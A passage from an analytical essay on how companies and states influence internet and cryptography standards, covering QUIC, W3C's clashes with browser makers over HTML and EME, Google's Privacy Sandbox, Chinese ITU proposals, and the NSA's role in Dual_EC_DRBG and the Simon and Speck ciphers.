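The switch to TLS 1.3 is the largest change in the table, but it is weak evidence that the group overruled Google. Two computers have to agree on secret keys before they can encrypt anything they send each other. Google's engineers had written their own method for this because TLS 1.3 did not exist yet, and they had said they would replace it once it did. The change still mattered because it based QUIC's security on a protocol that many outside cryptographers had examined.

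The remaining changes required more work from Google. The packet formats changed so much that Google's version and the IETF's were incompatible, and Google had to rebuild its browser and servers to match. In October 2020 it began moving Chrome users to the IETF version, some months before the standard was final. The group had hoped to finish in December 2018 but published the standard in May 2021, and HTTP/3 followed in 2022.

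Google may have given way on so much because it could change QUIC fairly easily even after deploying it. It updated Chrome every few weeks and owned the servers at the other end, so it could replace one version with another. A company that had built its design into millions of routers would have had more reason to resist changes to the packet format. The group still had a reason to keep the outline of Google's design, because Google could have kept its private version if the talks had failed. Google would then have lost the wider use it wanted, however.

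### What network operators may see

Anyone on the route between two computers can read the headers of TCP packets. Network operators use them to count lost packets, measure delays and find out whether a fault lies in their own network. Some equipment also alters the traffic, or is built on the assumption that headers will always look the way they do now. Once enough equipment depends on a detail, nobody can change that detail without breaking connections, a problem engineers call ossification. Nottingham gives this as a reason to encrypt, since networks cannot come to depend on a field they cannot read.

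In late 2017 the group had still not decided what, if anything, to do for the operators. The draft exposed little more than a packet number and an optional connection identifier. Zimmermann, a researcher who measured the use of QUIC, remembered heated debates at the IETF over a single bit, and was surprised how often a session still ended in rough consensus.

The final standard hid the packet number too. In return, network operators got the spin bit, which the two computers flip once per round trip so that a network can estimate delay by timing the flips. Support is optional, and computers that support it must switch it off for at least one in sixteen network paths or connections, chosen at random, so that users who turn it off for privacy do not stand out.

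Hiding traffic from network operators suited Google, which could still see its own traffic at both ends. The operators had less say in the design and were worse off. But the IETF had declared in 2014, after Edward Snowden's disclosures, that protocol designers should treat mass surveillance as an attack. The group also hid the packet numbers, which Google's own design had left visible. The operators seem to have lost mainly because many people at the IETF already thought traffic should be hidden from networks, a view Google happened to share.

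### Authors, employers and names

Author counts would not have predicted any of this. *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* (McQuistin, Karan and colleagues, 2021) tallies the employers of people who wrote RFCs, the IETF's published documents. In 2020 about 12 percent of authors worked for Cisco, 7.1 percent for Huawei and 3.8 percent for Google. Between 2001 and 2020 authorship became more concentrated among employers, with the share from the ten largest affiliations rising from 25.6 to 35.4 percent, and more international, with the share from North America falling from 75 to 44 percent.

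*Two decades of IETF affiliations* (Zhang, McQuistin and colleagues, 2025) extended the record to 2023. The number of individuals taking part fell, while the concentration of activity among organisations stayed roughly stable. The paper could identify an employer for only 41 percent of the 73,764 people in its data. In the IETF's snapshot for 2025, 53.3 percent of participants came from business, 22.2 percent from academia and 9.2 percent from civil society.

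*Analysing Internet Standards Data* (Perkins, Castro and colleagues, 2026) warns that such counts miss informal coordination and control over agendas, and that consultants may work for clients the record doesn't name. For example, Jana Iyengar, an editor of the main QUIC standard, had left Google for Fastly by the time it was published, so its title page lists editors from Fastly and Mozilla. A count by employer would give Google no credit for the document.

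Keeping up with the work also took time that smaller participants may not have had. The QUIC group debated most points on GitHub, and the mailing list for its issues carried 16,612 messages in 2020 (McQuistin, 2021, *Analysis of IETF mailing lists in 2020*).

In a 1990 study, *Technological choice in voluntary standards committees*, Martin Weiss and Marvin Sirbu compared rival technologies that had come before committees. They found that a technology did better when larger firms backed it and when its backers submitted more written contributions. The second finding fits SPDY and QUIC well, since Google brought a full text and measurements to the IETF. It does not show whether backers succeeded through expertise or some other advantage, because a firm that understands a technology will also have more to write about it. The effect of firm size is harder to attribute to expertise, although large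 firms do employ more specialists.

*What's in a (Missing) Name?* (Simcoe and Waguespack, 2009) provides a cleaner test. The IETF announced each new draft in an email that listed its authors. Between 2000 and 2003, when submissions piled up before meetings, clerks sometimes typed "et al." in place of names. The clerks' workload was unrelated to how good an author was, and readers could still find every name on the draft's front page. The sample contained 3,719 drafts that people had submitted on their own initiative and 1,326 working-group drafts. Simcoe and Waguespack counted authors as high-status if they had ever chaired a working group.

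Of the individual submissions with no chair among the authors and no "et al.", 5.5 percent were eventually published. A named chair among the authors raised the chance by about 10 percentage points. When "et al." hid the chair's name, that advantage fell by 6.6 points, after subtracting the effect of "et al." on drafts by other authors. Roughly two-thirds of a chair's advantage therefore came from readers seeing the name in an email. The 2011 published version, *Status, Quality, and Attention*, puts the share at up to three-quarters.

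Hiding a chair's name made no difference to working-group drafts, which already had people's attention and were published 47 percent of the time. About 80 new or revised drafts arrived each week, averaging 23 pages, and readers seem to have used names to decide which to open. Drafts that showed a chair's name were mentioned on more mailing lists. Simcoe and Waguespack found little sign that chairs were getting weak work published, since patents cited chairs' published documents about as often as other people's, but they call this conclusion tentative.

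The estimates rest on only 127 individual drafts in which "et al." hid a chair's name. When the analysis also controlled for how much the authors had published before, the effect of hiding a chair's name fell to about zero, while the effect of hiding a publication record remained. It is therefore unclear which part of a reputation readers were responding to. The study is also about people, so it isn't direct evidence about companies. A company with many well-known engineers can probably get its early ideas read more easily, but QUIC hardly needed this help because it was already in large-scale use by 2016.

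### The cap on the nominating committee

The IETF does limit any one company's influence over who leads it. A nominating committee nominates a candidate for each open seat on the steering group, which approves standards, and on the other leadership bodies. Other bodies then confirm the choices. The IETF draws the committee's voting members at random from eligible volunteers and allows no more than two with the same primary affiliation.

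The committee has ten voting members. If 20 of 100 volunteers worked for one company, a random draw without the cap would give that company three or more seats about 32 percent of the time. The cap limits the company to two seats however many of its employees volunteer, so vote-packing like that by Microsoft's partners in Sweden would gain it very little.

But the cap covers only the people who choose the leaders. It does not limit how many drafts a company submits, how many editors it supplies or how many engineers it sends to a working group. It also could not have affected Google's main advantage with SPDY and QUIC, which came from owning both a browser and the servers it connected to. A rule about primary affiliation may also miss a contractor who depends on one large client.

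### Preferences about AI

In 2025 the IETF set up a working group called AI Preferences, and nobody brought it a tested product. The group will standardise ways for people to express preferences about how AI developers collect and process content, according to the charter reproduced in StandICT.eu's *IETF AI Preferences Working Group*. It is not building a way to enforce those preferences. The closest precedent is robots.txt, the file website owners use to tell automated visitors which pages to leave alone.

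*A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) is the main draft. Paul Keller works for Open Future, a European digital-policy organisation, and Martin Thomson works for Mozilla. Thomson is also writing a companion draft with Gary Illyes of Google on attaching preferences to web content. He edited the first HTTP/2 draft while at Microsoft and the QUIC standard while at Mozilla, which makes him the most constant participant in all this work.

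Progress has been slow. An earlier final call for comments within the group did not produce consensus. By March 2026 the group had removed many of the contentious terms from the vocabulary, and according to its minutes (IETF, 2026) it made progress at special meetings but little between them. IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page gave August 2026 as the target for both documents, although the companion draft had already lapsed. On 19 August Keller and Thomson posted a new version of the vocabulary with a warning that its contents did not reflect consensus, in whole or in part.

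That version has two categories. A publisher who writes "train-ai=n, search=y" refuses to let a page be used to train models that generate content, but allows search engines to list it. Search means sending users to the original page with a link and perhaps an excerpt, but no summary, so a search company could not treat permission to list a page as permission to summarise it. But neither category covers summaries, or answers that an AI system composes from a page it has just fetched, so a publisher cannot use this vocabulary to refuse them. Whoever receives a preference may also decide whether to follow it.

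Google has a stake in these definitions because it runs a search engine and trains models, but the author list gives no sign that it controls the text. The delay probably has more to do with the subject than with Google's influence. Google could show with measurements that SPDY and QUIC made pages load faster, and publishers wanted faster pages too. But a newspaper and an AI company can't use measurements to settle who should decide what happens to an article. When a group cannot agree on a term, it leaves the term out, which benefits companies already using the content.

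## Browser makers at the W3C

Google could test HTTP/2 and QUIC between its own browser and its own servers, but most websites won't rely on a new web page feature until it also works in other companies' browsers. If Chrome, Safari and Firefox don't implement a W3C standard, web developers won't use it, because it would fail for most of their visitors. The makers of the main browsers can therefore block a standard in practice, even if W3C members vote for it.

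The veto depends on having users. Brendan Eich, then a leader of Mozilla, which makes Firefox, wrote in *The Bridge of Khazad-DRM* (2013) that Mozilla needed enough market share to influence developers, and through them standards. A browser maker with few users can't stop others from using a feature by refusing to support it, and may lose the users it has.

### How browser makers took over HTML

In the early 2000s the W3C wanted to replace HTML, the language of web pages, with a stricter variant called XHTML. A group of browser developers disliked this plan and the W3C's slow pace, and formed a rival body in 2004, the Web Hypertext Application Technology Working Group (WHATWG), according to a report quoted in Tsai's *Browser Vendors Win War With W3C* (2019). The WHATWG made progress on what became HTML5, while the W3C's new version of XHTML remained unfinished. Pulse 2.0's *W3C And WHATWG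 Agree To Collaborate On A Single Version Of HTML* (2019) reports that the W3C agreed in 2006 to work with the WHATWG and closed its XHTML 2 group in 2009. In 2012 the two bodies began editing separate versions of HTML5.

The dispute reached its peak in April 2018, when the W3C planned to approve its own version 4.1 of the Document Object Model (DOM), the scheme scripts use to read and change a page. All four members of the WHATWG (Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla) objected. *Browser vendors win war with W3C over HTML and DOM standards* reports that although the W3C had hundreds of other members, the new version stalled and no major browser adopted it.

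Thirteen months later the two bodies signed an agreement, which W3C (2019) published in full. Under it, the WHATWG does most of the work on HTML and the DOM. The W3C dropped its plans for HTML 5.3 and DOM 4.1 and stopped publishing separate versions. About every six months the WHATWG issues a snapshot of its text, and the W3C expects to endorse at least one a year as a Recommendation, its name for a finished standard. Anyone who wants a change has to raise it with the WHATWG's editors.

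If the editors reject an objection, a W3C group can take it to the WHATWG's steering group, ask a panel of technical advisers for a non-binding opinion, and finally go to the W3C's Director. A Director who agrees with the objection cannot change the WHATWG's text, but the W3C can withhold its endorsement or add a companion document. If negotiations fail, the W3C can publish a different version, and the WHATWG may then end the agreement. Most of the terms are not legally binding, and either side can leave on nine months' notice.

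The right to publish a different version gives the W3C little bargaining power, because it had just tried that with DOM 4.1 and the browser makers had ignored the result. In June 2021 the W3C and the WHATWG extended the arrangement to more specifications (W3C 2021). The W3C website now directs readers to the WHATWG's text as the current HTML standard.

The browser makers succeeded with HTML partly because of their expertise. They knew what they could build and what existing pages needed, and XHTML 2 was in trouble long before anyone used a veto. But the W3C gave up DOM 4.1 at least partly because the other members could do nothing with a text that no browser would run. No single company won control. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla are rivals, and their veto was so effective in 2018 because all four used it together.

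### Encrypted Media Extensions

Film studios require services such as Netflix to use digital rights management (DRM), software meant to stop people copying films. Browsers had no built-in DRM, so viewers had to install plug-ins such as Adobe Flash. On 21 February 2012 engineers from Google, Microsoft and Netflix sent the W3C's HTML group a proposal called Encrypted Media Extensions (EME). Bateman (2012), writing for the three, argued that without such a feature many companies could not move their services to the web. Hickson (2012), who edited the HTML standard, replied half an hour later that the proposal was unethical and would not protect content robustly.

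EME connects a web page to a separate program, the decryption module. As Mozilla (2014) explains, the site sends a film as an encrypted file that names the keys needed to unlock it but does not contain them. The module writes a request for the keys. A script on the page sends this request to the site's key server and passes the reply to the module, which then decrypts the film. A site can send the same file and script to every browser. But EME does not specify the module, which is a closed program that resists inspection, and each type of module needs its own key server.

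Watson (2012), who represented Netflix, expected Microsoft and Google, two of the three sponsors, to supply the modules that the standard left out, based on their existing products. Nobody brought the HTML group a competing proposal, according to W3C's *Perspectives on Encrypted Media Extension Reaching First Public Working Draft*, so EME became the starting text. Its main editors came from the same three companies, as Streaming Media's *W3C Announces Publication of EME as a Recommendation or Web Standard* notes.

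By May 2014 Netflix was already using EME to send films to Internet Explorer and Chrome OS. Mozilla would have preferred watermarking, which marks each copy with the buyer's identity instead of locking it. But Netflix accounted for a third of North American internet traffic in the evening peak, and Mozilla expected many people to switch browsers if Firefox could not play Netflix films. Mozilla therefore decided it had "little choice" but to support EME.

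Mozilla still had some say over how EME worked in Firefox. It put Adobe's decryption module in a sandbox with no access to the user's disk or network, and gave each website a different identifier for the same device to make tracking harder.

### The covenant and the vote

The main objection concerned laws against bypassing DRM, such as section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act. These laws can apply even to someone who bypasses DRM for an otherwise lawful purpose. A researcher who finds a security flaw in a decryption module may therefore risk a lawsuit for reporting it, even though millions of people run the module.

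The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group and W3C member, says in its resignation letter that it offered to drop its opposition if members signed a covenant. They would agree not to use such laws over EME unless they also had another legal claim, such as copyright infringement. Film companies could still have sued pirates. According to EFF, Netflix rejected even a version that protected only people who revealed privacy flaws.

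The two sides disagree about how the covenant failed. The W3C described several months of task force work in 2016, hundreds of emails, and a large majority of members opposed to both EFF's wording and a variant. EFF complained in its appeal that nobody had ever put the question to the membership. Outsiders cannot easily settle this because the W3C keeps discussions among its members' representatives confidential. The working group did not take up the covenant. Its chair, Paul Cotton of Microsoft, ruled that the covenant fell outside the group's charter, and the W3C defended his ruling.

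The other large dispute was over accessibility. The W3C tested EME and found that it did not block captions, transcripts or audio descriptions. EFF asked who would produce them. A simple program could scan Netflix's whole catalogue for flashing lights that might trigger epileptic seizures, but it would have to bypass the encryption to analyse the video. The W3C's tests did not address that objection. Vision Australia, Britain's Royal National Institute of Blind People and other organisations with experience in the field also objected to EME.

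On 6 July 2017 Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web and the W3C's Director, approved EME. He sorted the objections into seven groups, and W3C's *Disposition of Comments for Encrypted Media Extensions and Director's decision* (2017) responds to each. He thought EME's text already dealt with some of them, and asked the editors to state the limits on decryption modules more clearly. He overruled the demand for a covenant because only a minority of members had made it. He agreed that encrypted films might be lost to archives, but considered this a problem with DRM and copyright law, outside the W3C's remit.

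EFF then asked for a vote of the members, in what it called the first appeal against the Director in W3C history. Mercier (2017) announced that more than 5 percent of members had supported the request, enough to force a vote. Members voted on whether they approved of the decision to publish, not on whether they wanted a covenant. According to W3C (2017), 108 members supported the decision, 57 opposed it and 20 abstained. Supporters made up 65 percent of those who took a side, but fewer than half of the W3C's more than 400 members took part. The W3C published the standard on 18 September, and EFF resigned.

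### Would EME have existed anyway?

Berners-Lee had given his reasons in February 2017, in W3C's *On EME in HTML5*. He argued that the W3C had no power to forbid DRM, so refusing to work on EME would not stop it. He expected that browser makers would then build EME elsewhere, or that film companies would move viewers to their own apps, which can collect far more information about them, whereas a browser can at least confine the decryption module.

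Critics thought the W3C had more power than that. In a comment on the post, one reader quoted the campaigner Zak Rogoff, who argued that a refusal could not have ended DRM but would have weakened its standing with the public. The campaign's reply, Day Against DRM's *Response to Tim Berners-Lee's defeatist post about DRM in Web standards*, added that EME still made viewers run proprietary software, because every decryption module in use was proprietary. Berners-Lee conceded that EME did not define how well a sandbox had to protect the user, although Firefox and Chrome both used one.

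The supporters were very probably right that the feature would have existed anyway, since Netflix was using it more than three years before the W3C approved it. This also helps explain why the covenant failed. Berners-Lee wrote that future historians might attribute the failure to the EME standard's lack of leverage, and might also note that the companies in the working group were not the ones most likely to sue. The W3C could withhold its name, staff and patent rules, but by 2016 almost all browsers already supported EME.

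Google, Microsoft and Netflix had supplied the only draft, most of the editing and the first working versions, and no opponent offered anything comparable. The companies' knowledge of video streaming explains much of the design, but it hardly explains the missing covenant, which concerned lawsuits, not software. The critics did change the text. In *Reflections on the EME debate*, W3C chief executive Jeff Jaffe credited them with improvements to security, privacy and accessibility. They also helped delay approval until more than five years after the first proposal, but the sponsors could wait because their product was already in use.

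### FLoC and Topics

Google had less success with its plans for online advertising. Many advertisers rely on third-party cookies, small pieces of data that a company other than the website's owner stores in a visitor's browser. The company can then recognise that browser on other sites. In 2019 Google announced the Privacy Sandbox, a set of tools meant to replace these cookies in Chrome.

One proposal, Federated Learning of Cohorts (FLoC), would have sorted people into groups with similar browsing habits and let advertisers see each person's group. Digital-rights campaigners said it would worsen discrimination and predatory targeting, and Google dropped it at the start of 2022, as Fortune (2024) recounts. Its replacement, Topics, had Chrome derive a few broad interests from a person's recent browsing and share some of them with advertisers, occasionally adding a random one. Researchers showed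 that companies could still recognise people by combining these interests over time.

Mozilla and Apple declined to build either system into their browsers. Chrome had so many users that Google might not have needed their support. If Google had removed third-party cookies from Chrome, advertisers who wanted to reach its users would have had a strong reason to adopt Topics.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) impeded Google because it was concerned that Google would take tracking away from rival advertising businesses while keeping it for its own (CMA, 2025). It considered even Google's early announcements a likely abuse of a dominant position, because they made the industry expect Google to go ahead in ways that favoured itself. This kind of early commitment had helped Google elsewhere.

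In February 2022 Google gave legally binding commitments to consult outsiders, not to favour its own advertising business, and to let the CMA and the UK's data-protection regulator take part in designing the tools. The CMA (2022) described its new job as overseeing them from design to implementation. Google postponed removing cookies several times. In July 2024 it decided to keep them and ask users to choose, and in April 2025 it dropped the plan to ask users.

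Advertisers could therefore go on using cookies, and the CMA's review of tests suggested that they had good reason to, since publishers earned materially less when the new tools replaced cookies. On 17 October 2025, Google announced in Chavez's *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* (2025) that it would retire Topics and most of the other tools, citing low adoption. The CMA released Google from its commitments the same day, although all 15 respondents to the CMA's consultation had opposed this, partly because they feared that Google would change its mind again.

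In *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox*, Grib, Verna and colleagues (2026) measured the decline by visiting the 10,000 most popular websites every week from June 2025 to January 2026. Google had cleared 265 organisations to use its restricted tools, but only 50 used any Sandbox tool in the first week, and 41 in the last. Google's own DoubleClick was the heaviest user in June, but by January it had stopped using all but one tool. That tool, CHIPS, keeps a separate set of cookies for each website a person visits. About half the sites used it. Firefox also supports CHIPS, and developers only have to add a label to a cookie to use it. Google scheduled the removal of Topics for Chrome 150, in July 2026.

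Google supplied the designs, the browser and much of the early use. CHIPS, the most widely adopted of the tools it kept, changes only how some cookies work. Google also kept FedCM, a sign-in tool that other browsers support, but Grib and colleagues found it in use on only about 6 percent of the sites where they had accepted cookies. Other browser makers stopped Topics from becoming a common standard, but they could not have kept it out of Chrome. The regulator probably mattered more there, because it stopped Google from removing cookies on its own terms. The weak test results suggest that Topics might have failed even without resistance from the other browser makers or the regulator, as long as advertisers had a choice.

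### Two working versions

The W3C limits what one company can do alone by requiring evidence that a text works in practice before it becomes a Recommendation. For HTML and the DOM, the 2019 agreement requires two implementations, and the W3C treats any feature with fewer as information rather than a requirement. The WHATWG asks only for commitments to implement. Under the W3C's rule, a company has to persuade at least one other to build its design, and Topics would probably have fallen short. Google is working with other browser makers in a W3C group on its next attempt to measure the effect of advertisements.

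The rule affects only what the W3C will endorse. Chrome offered Topics to websites without that endorsement, and several browsers ran EME before it became a standard. The rule also does little to stop companies that agree with each other, since Google and Microsoft had two versions of EME running while they were still editing its specification. EFF and the organisations for blind people did not make browsers, so the rule gave them no way to hold EME back.

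The test also becomes easier to pass when browsers share code. Microsoft rebuilt Edge on Chrome's engine in 2020, so a feature that runs in both now proves less than it did when EME was new. That leaves Apple and Mozilla as the main independent checks on Google, and they need to be able to refuse a feature without losing too many users. Mozilla disliked both EME and Topics, but it risked losing users only by refusing EME, because people will change browsers to watch a film but hardly anyone would change to get better-targeted advertisements.

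## States as heavy contributors: Chinese telecom proposals and US cryptography

Apple, Google and Mozilla could each test a rival's proposal in their own browser, or refuse to build it. A delegate at ISO or at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, often has little besides the text and its writer's reputation by which to judge a proposal. China now sends the ITU more proposals than any other country does. The United States had an advantage in cryptography because few outsiders knew as much as the mathematicians at the National Security Agency (NSA), its electronic intelligence service. Both countries had some proposals accepted and others refused.

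### China's late start

American organisations held 22 chair or vice-chair posts in the ITU's standards groups between 2001 and 2004, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. They also supplied 60 rapporteurs, the people who lead the work on a single technical question. China had one vice-chair and three rapporteurs. In the mid-2000s, China promoted its own alternatives to Wi-Fi and the DVD, and both failed abroad.

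*A New "Great Game?"* (2022) describes how Chinese officials then changed their approach. Exovera, which belongs to an American defence contractor, wrote the study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) because Congress had asked for one. Exovera was therefore looking for a threat, but it also reported a good deal of evidence against one.

The Chinese state organises the country's standards work and pays for part of it. According to Clingendael, a Dutch research institute, one government body represents China at ISO and the IEC, and the industry ministry represents it at the ITU. Chinese experts fill in forms to report how many international posts they hold, how many meetings they attended and how many standards they led. In March 2022 a district of Beijing offered up to 30,000 yuan, then about $4,700, to any organisation that had helped write an international standard.

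Exovera's counts show how much participation grew. The members in the first row are mostly companies and universities. The later figures are from July 2022, except those for working groups, which are from December 2021.

| | China, 2012 | China, later | US, 2012 | US, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the ITU | 16 | 106 | 114 | 118 |
| ISO committee secretariats | 51 | 76 | 119 | 92 |
| ISO working groups led | 75 | 226 | 534 | 421 |

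The United States still held more posts than China at ISO, but China had moved well ahead at the ITU's standards arm. China's share of the documents submitted to the study groups there rose from 29 percent in 2012 to 53 percent in 2021, while the American share stayed at around 10 percent. Chinese rapporteurs or associate rapporteurs worked on 56 of the 81 technical questions the ITU considered between 2017 and 2021.

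But China held only two of the 11 study group chairs in those years, the same number as Japan and South Korea, and it held one in the next period. Exovera concludes that China dominates when places are unlimited and, when it has to compete for them, does about as well as other active countries.

### Proposals made and proposals adopted

At the ITU, a count of adopted texts is hardly better evidence of influence than a count of submissions, because almost everything passes. Exovera examined 2,766 projects from 2017 to 2022 and found only two that the ITU had formally refused to approve, neither of them Chinese. Chinese organisations backed more than 65 percent of the projects that listed supporters, but most projects listed none, so the Chinese share of the total was about 23 percent.

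Approval is harder to get at 3GPP, the partnership that writes the technical specifications for mobile networks, which turns down most of what companies submit. The Chinese equipment maker Huawei made 43,753 contributions on 5G, the most of any company, according to figures from the research firm ABI reproduced in IEEE ComSoc's *ABI Research*. 3GPP approved 15,266 of them, or 35 percent. SESEC gives a lower rate for a group of four Chinese companies, with a little over 2,000 approvals from more than 10,000 contributions by October 2021. A report by another research firm, Strategy Analytics, quoted by the news site Huawei Update, also ranked Huawei first for volume, but ranked Ericsson first for chairs and Nokia first for the share of papers approved.

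Even an approved contribution can range from a corrected formula to the core of a radio design. Payments and targets inflate the numbers further. Exovera reports that Chinese authorities sometimes encouraged organisations to split their submissions, and that foreign experts complained of many weak proposals that solved no real problem. Some of the people whose views it collected thought that being trusted on a committee mattered more than votes or written contributions.

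China has had more effect through a smaller number of early texts. In 2013 it proposed that the joint committee of ISO and the IEC study "smart cities", which use sensors and data to run services such as transport. A Chinese engineer led the study, and two years later the committee turned it into a permanent working group. Up to 2022, every convenor and secretary of that group was Chinese. Chinese authors also wrote ISO's reference architecture for the internet of things, which sets out and names the parts of such a system, although China held no formal leadership post in the relevant groups. Later standards build on documents like these, so whoever writes the early ones may influence standards they never work on. The same opportunity exists in ISO's committee on AI, where China is also active.

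### A fair share or a state campaign

*Standardization in China*, by Gong and Zhang, gives a sympathetic account of this growth. In it, China reformed a government-led system, invested in research and moved from following international standards to helping lead them, with telecommunications, high-speed rail and solar energy as examples. On this view, China is a late entrant taking a share that fits its industry. The argument has some force, because if the United States had 60 rapporteurs in 2004 because its engineers knew the most about telecommunications, the same explanation should apply to Huawei, which makes much of the world's network equipment.

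Western governments worry mainly about who directs the engineers. If a ministry sets priorities and pays for results, several companies that look independent may all push the same position, possibly for reasons unrelated to engineering. ITIF (2021), a Washington think tank, warned that when governments coordinate standards work, they risk locking in inferior designs and splitting global standards into regional ones, though it did not think the counts of patents, posts and submissions were a reason to panic.

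Both descriptions can be true of the same delegation. Büthe and Mattli found in their survey that European manufacturers also gained from having a single national position, and few people regard that as an abuse. The Chinese case differs partly because of the state's role and partly because of what some of the proposals were for.

### Facial recognition at the ITU

By 2019 Chinese companies, including ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom, were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video surveillance. *Geopolitics of digital standards* (2021) includes a facial-recognition proposal among its case studies of Chinese standard-setting. The companies had relevant knowledge because they made or operated such systems, but they also stood to gain if governments wrote descriptions of their products into the requirements for public contracts.

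The proposals alarmed human-rights groups because a technical requirement can decide policy. A standard for a surveillance system may specify what the system should be able to recognise and store about the people it monitors. A government that buys equipment built to that standard gets those functions even if no one there has debated them. Exovera makes a similar point about the smart-city indicators that Chinese editors wrote, which can influence how much security and data sharing people come to expect.

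ITU study groups rarely reject a proposal once they take it up. The people with most reason to object, such as those the cameras would film, are represented only if a government or a paying member speaks for them. The ITU also keeps its working documents from non-members and removes the editors' names from finished texts, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much of a company's draft survived. The Chinese companies clearly set the agenda here, but their influence on the content is much harder to establish, and ITU standards are voluntary in any case.

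### New IP

Huawei's plan for a new kind of internet met far more resistance. In 2018 the ITU formed a group to study what networks might need by 2030 for uses such as holographic calls and remote control of machines, which require very fast and precisely timed data delivery. According to the Internet Society, a non-profit that supports the open internet, Huawei proposed "New IP" to meet those needs. In September 2019 Huawei, China Mobile, China Unicom and the Chinese industry ministry presented the plan to the ITU's advisory group for standards and asked for a formal structure to work on it.

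Hogewoning, writing for the organisation that hands out internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East, thought New IP was clearly meant to replace the IETF's core protocols in the long run, although the proposal did not state this. His organisation used its ITU membership to object.

The IETF replied on 30 March 2020 with a formal letter, *Response to "LS on New IP, Shaping Future Network"*. The letter, which China's academic network CERNET (2020) reposted, says that the IETF had seen no evidence of a need for a "monolithic" new design. It also corrects several of the plan's premises. For example, Huawei and its partners had claimed that the present network was designed for only two kinds of device, telephones and computers, and the IETF pointed to its existing work on connected sensors and appliances.

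The IETF had its own position to protect, since New IP would have moved some of its work to a body where governments vote. The European telecommunications operators' view is more informative because they had no protocol of their own to defend and many of them bought equipment from Huawei. Their association, ETNO, declined to support the plan. Huawei began calling it "Future Vertical Communications Networks" in July 2020, but the new name did not persuade the critics, and the ITU did not adopt the plan.

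New IP was easier to refuse than Google's QUIC because Google could use QUIC by itself, whereas a replacement for the internet's basic protocols is useful only if thousands of independent networks install it. Those networks already had working protocols that the IETF kept extending, so their operators lost little by refusing. China's share of the documents submitted to the ITU did not change that. Mistrust of the Chinese government probably hardened the opposition, but any company would have struggled to win support for the plan.

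### Dual_EC_DRBG

The NSA needed far fewer documents to change a standard. Encryption depends on secret numbers that nobody can guess, which computers produce with a random number generator. The generator stores a hidden number, called its state. At each step it computes an output from the state and then replaces the state with a new one. Anyone who learns the state can predict every later output.

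Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC, is a generator of this kind with two published constants, P and Q. It uses P to update the state and Q to compute the output. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen explain in *Dual EC* (2015) that whoever created the constants could have kept a secret number linking one to the other. Anyone with that number can work out the next state from a single output. When a browser opens a secure connection, some of the generator's outputs cross the internet in plain view, and later ones become the secret keys. An eavesdropper who has the secret number can use the visible outputs to calculate the keys. Without it, the eavesdropper would have to solve a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time.

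Bernstein and other researchers tested whether this would work in practice. They replaced the constants in commercial software with ones whose secret number they knew, then attacked their own connections. A small cluster of computers needed about two seconds to break one RSA Security product and at most about three hours to break Microsoft's.

By the summer of 2003, a subcommittee of ISO and the IEC had an advanced draft standard for random number generators that did not include Dual EC, and 19 of the 24 countries that voted had approved the draft. Only the United States objected to the whole document. It attached a 153-page replacement, taken from unfinished American work, which contained Dual EC and both constants. A first draft is normally hard to replace, but the subcommittee switched to the American text, and in 2005 ISO published a standard that included Dual EC.

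NIST published its own version in 2006, listing two of its employees as authors, and no known document from that time identified the NSA as the source of Dual EC. One of the two, John Kelsey, had written in his working notes that the mathematics was at the limit of his ability, and had asked for help from colleagues or "one of the NSA guys". In October 2004 he asked Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop, where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was essentially the public half of a key pair. He added that the NSA had blocked another way of generating Q and had told him not to discuss the idea publicly. That method would have made it much harder for anyone to hold the secret number.

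NIST gave way because its staff lacked the expertise to judge Dual EC. This differs from the optimistic theory, in which specialists recognise the best solution. Outside specialists who could judge Dual EC were unimpressed. It was thousands of times slower than the alternatives, and in 2006 researchers in Norway and the Netherlands showed that its outputs were measurably uneven. In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed publicly how the constants could hide a key. NIST kept Dual EC because it had no evidence that anyone held such a key. Under the standard, users could generate their own constants, but a product that needed US government certification had to use the NSA's.

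In September 2013 newspapers reported on documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the NSA. According to *The New York Times*, classified memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness and had pushed the standard on ISO, an effort it privately called "a challenge in finesse". That December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million to make Dual EC the default in one of its products. NIST then removed Dual EC from its standard.

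Nobody outside the agency has produced the secret number. Richard George, a retired NSA official, said in 2014 that he had wanted Dual EC in the standard only for the agency's own use, and had expected everyone else to avoid it because it was so slow and ugly. His account is hard to reconcile with the payment to RSA Security, which put Dual EC into other people's products.

### Simon and Speck

The NSA published two ciphers, Simon and Speck, in the summer of 2013, a few months before those reports appeared. Both encrypt data on small devices with little computing power, such as sensors and radio tags. The United States proposed them to the same ISO subcommittee in 2014, and two of the ciphers' designers became the project's editors. Most public information about the meetings that followed comes from opponents of the ciphers.

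Russia backed the American proposal at the outset, while Germany and Norway opposed it, so the dispute did not follow the usual alliances. Several experts asked for a design rationale, which a cipher's designers normally provide to explain their choices and describe the attacks they have tried. The NSA's team first replied that this was not its job. When the experts discussed Dual EC at a meeting in October 2015, the opponents recall an NSA delegate saying that the agency had apologised and that it was time to move on.

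The NSA released a design rationale in 2017, and experts then argued about what it proved. A cipher such as Simon repeats a scrambling step, called a round, many times. Researchers attack versions with fewer rounds, and the safety margin is the share of rounds still out of reach. The NSA put the margin at around 30 percent on average and above 25 percent in every case. Opponents used the paper's own estimates to calculate margins of 12.5 to 27.8 percent for all but one version of Simon, and no more than 18.2 percent for any version of Speck. The designers replied that their critics had mistaken a deliberately cautious figure for an exact one, and the designers then halved that figure. Nobody had broken either cipher with all its rounds.

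The NSA also attested that it knew of no technique that it or anyone else could use to exploit the ciphers. At a meeting in October 2017, however, its editors declined to answer when experts asked whether the agency knew of attacks that academics had not yet found. The value of the NSA's assurance depended on its reputation. Ashur and Luykx, two of the opposing experts, called their 2018 talk *How we avoided a second Dual EC DRBG fiasco*, which suggests that they gave the assurance little weight. Their stated objection was that the NSA had constantly refused to explain its design decisions.

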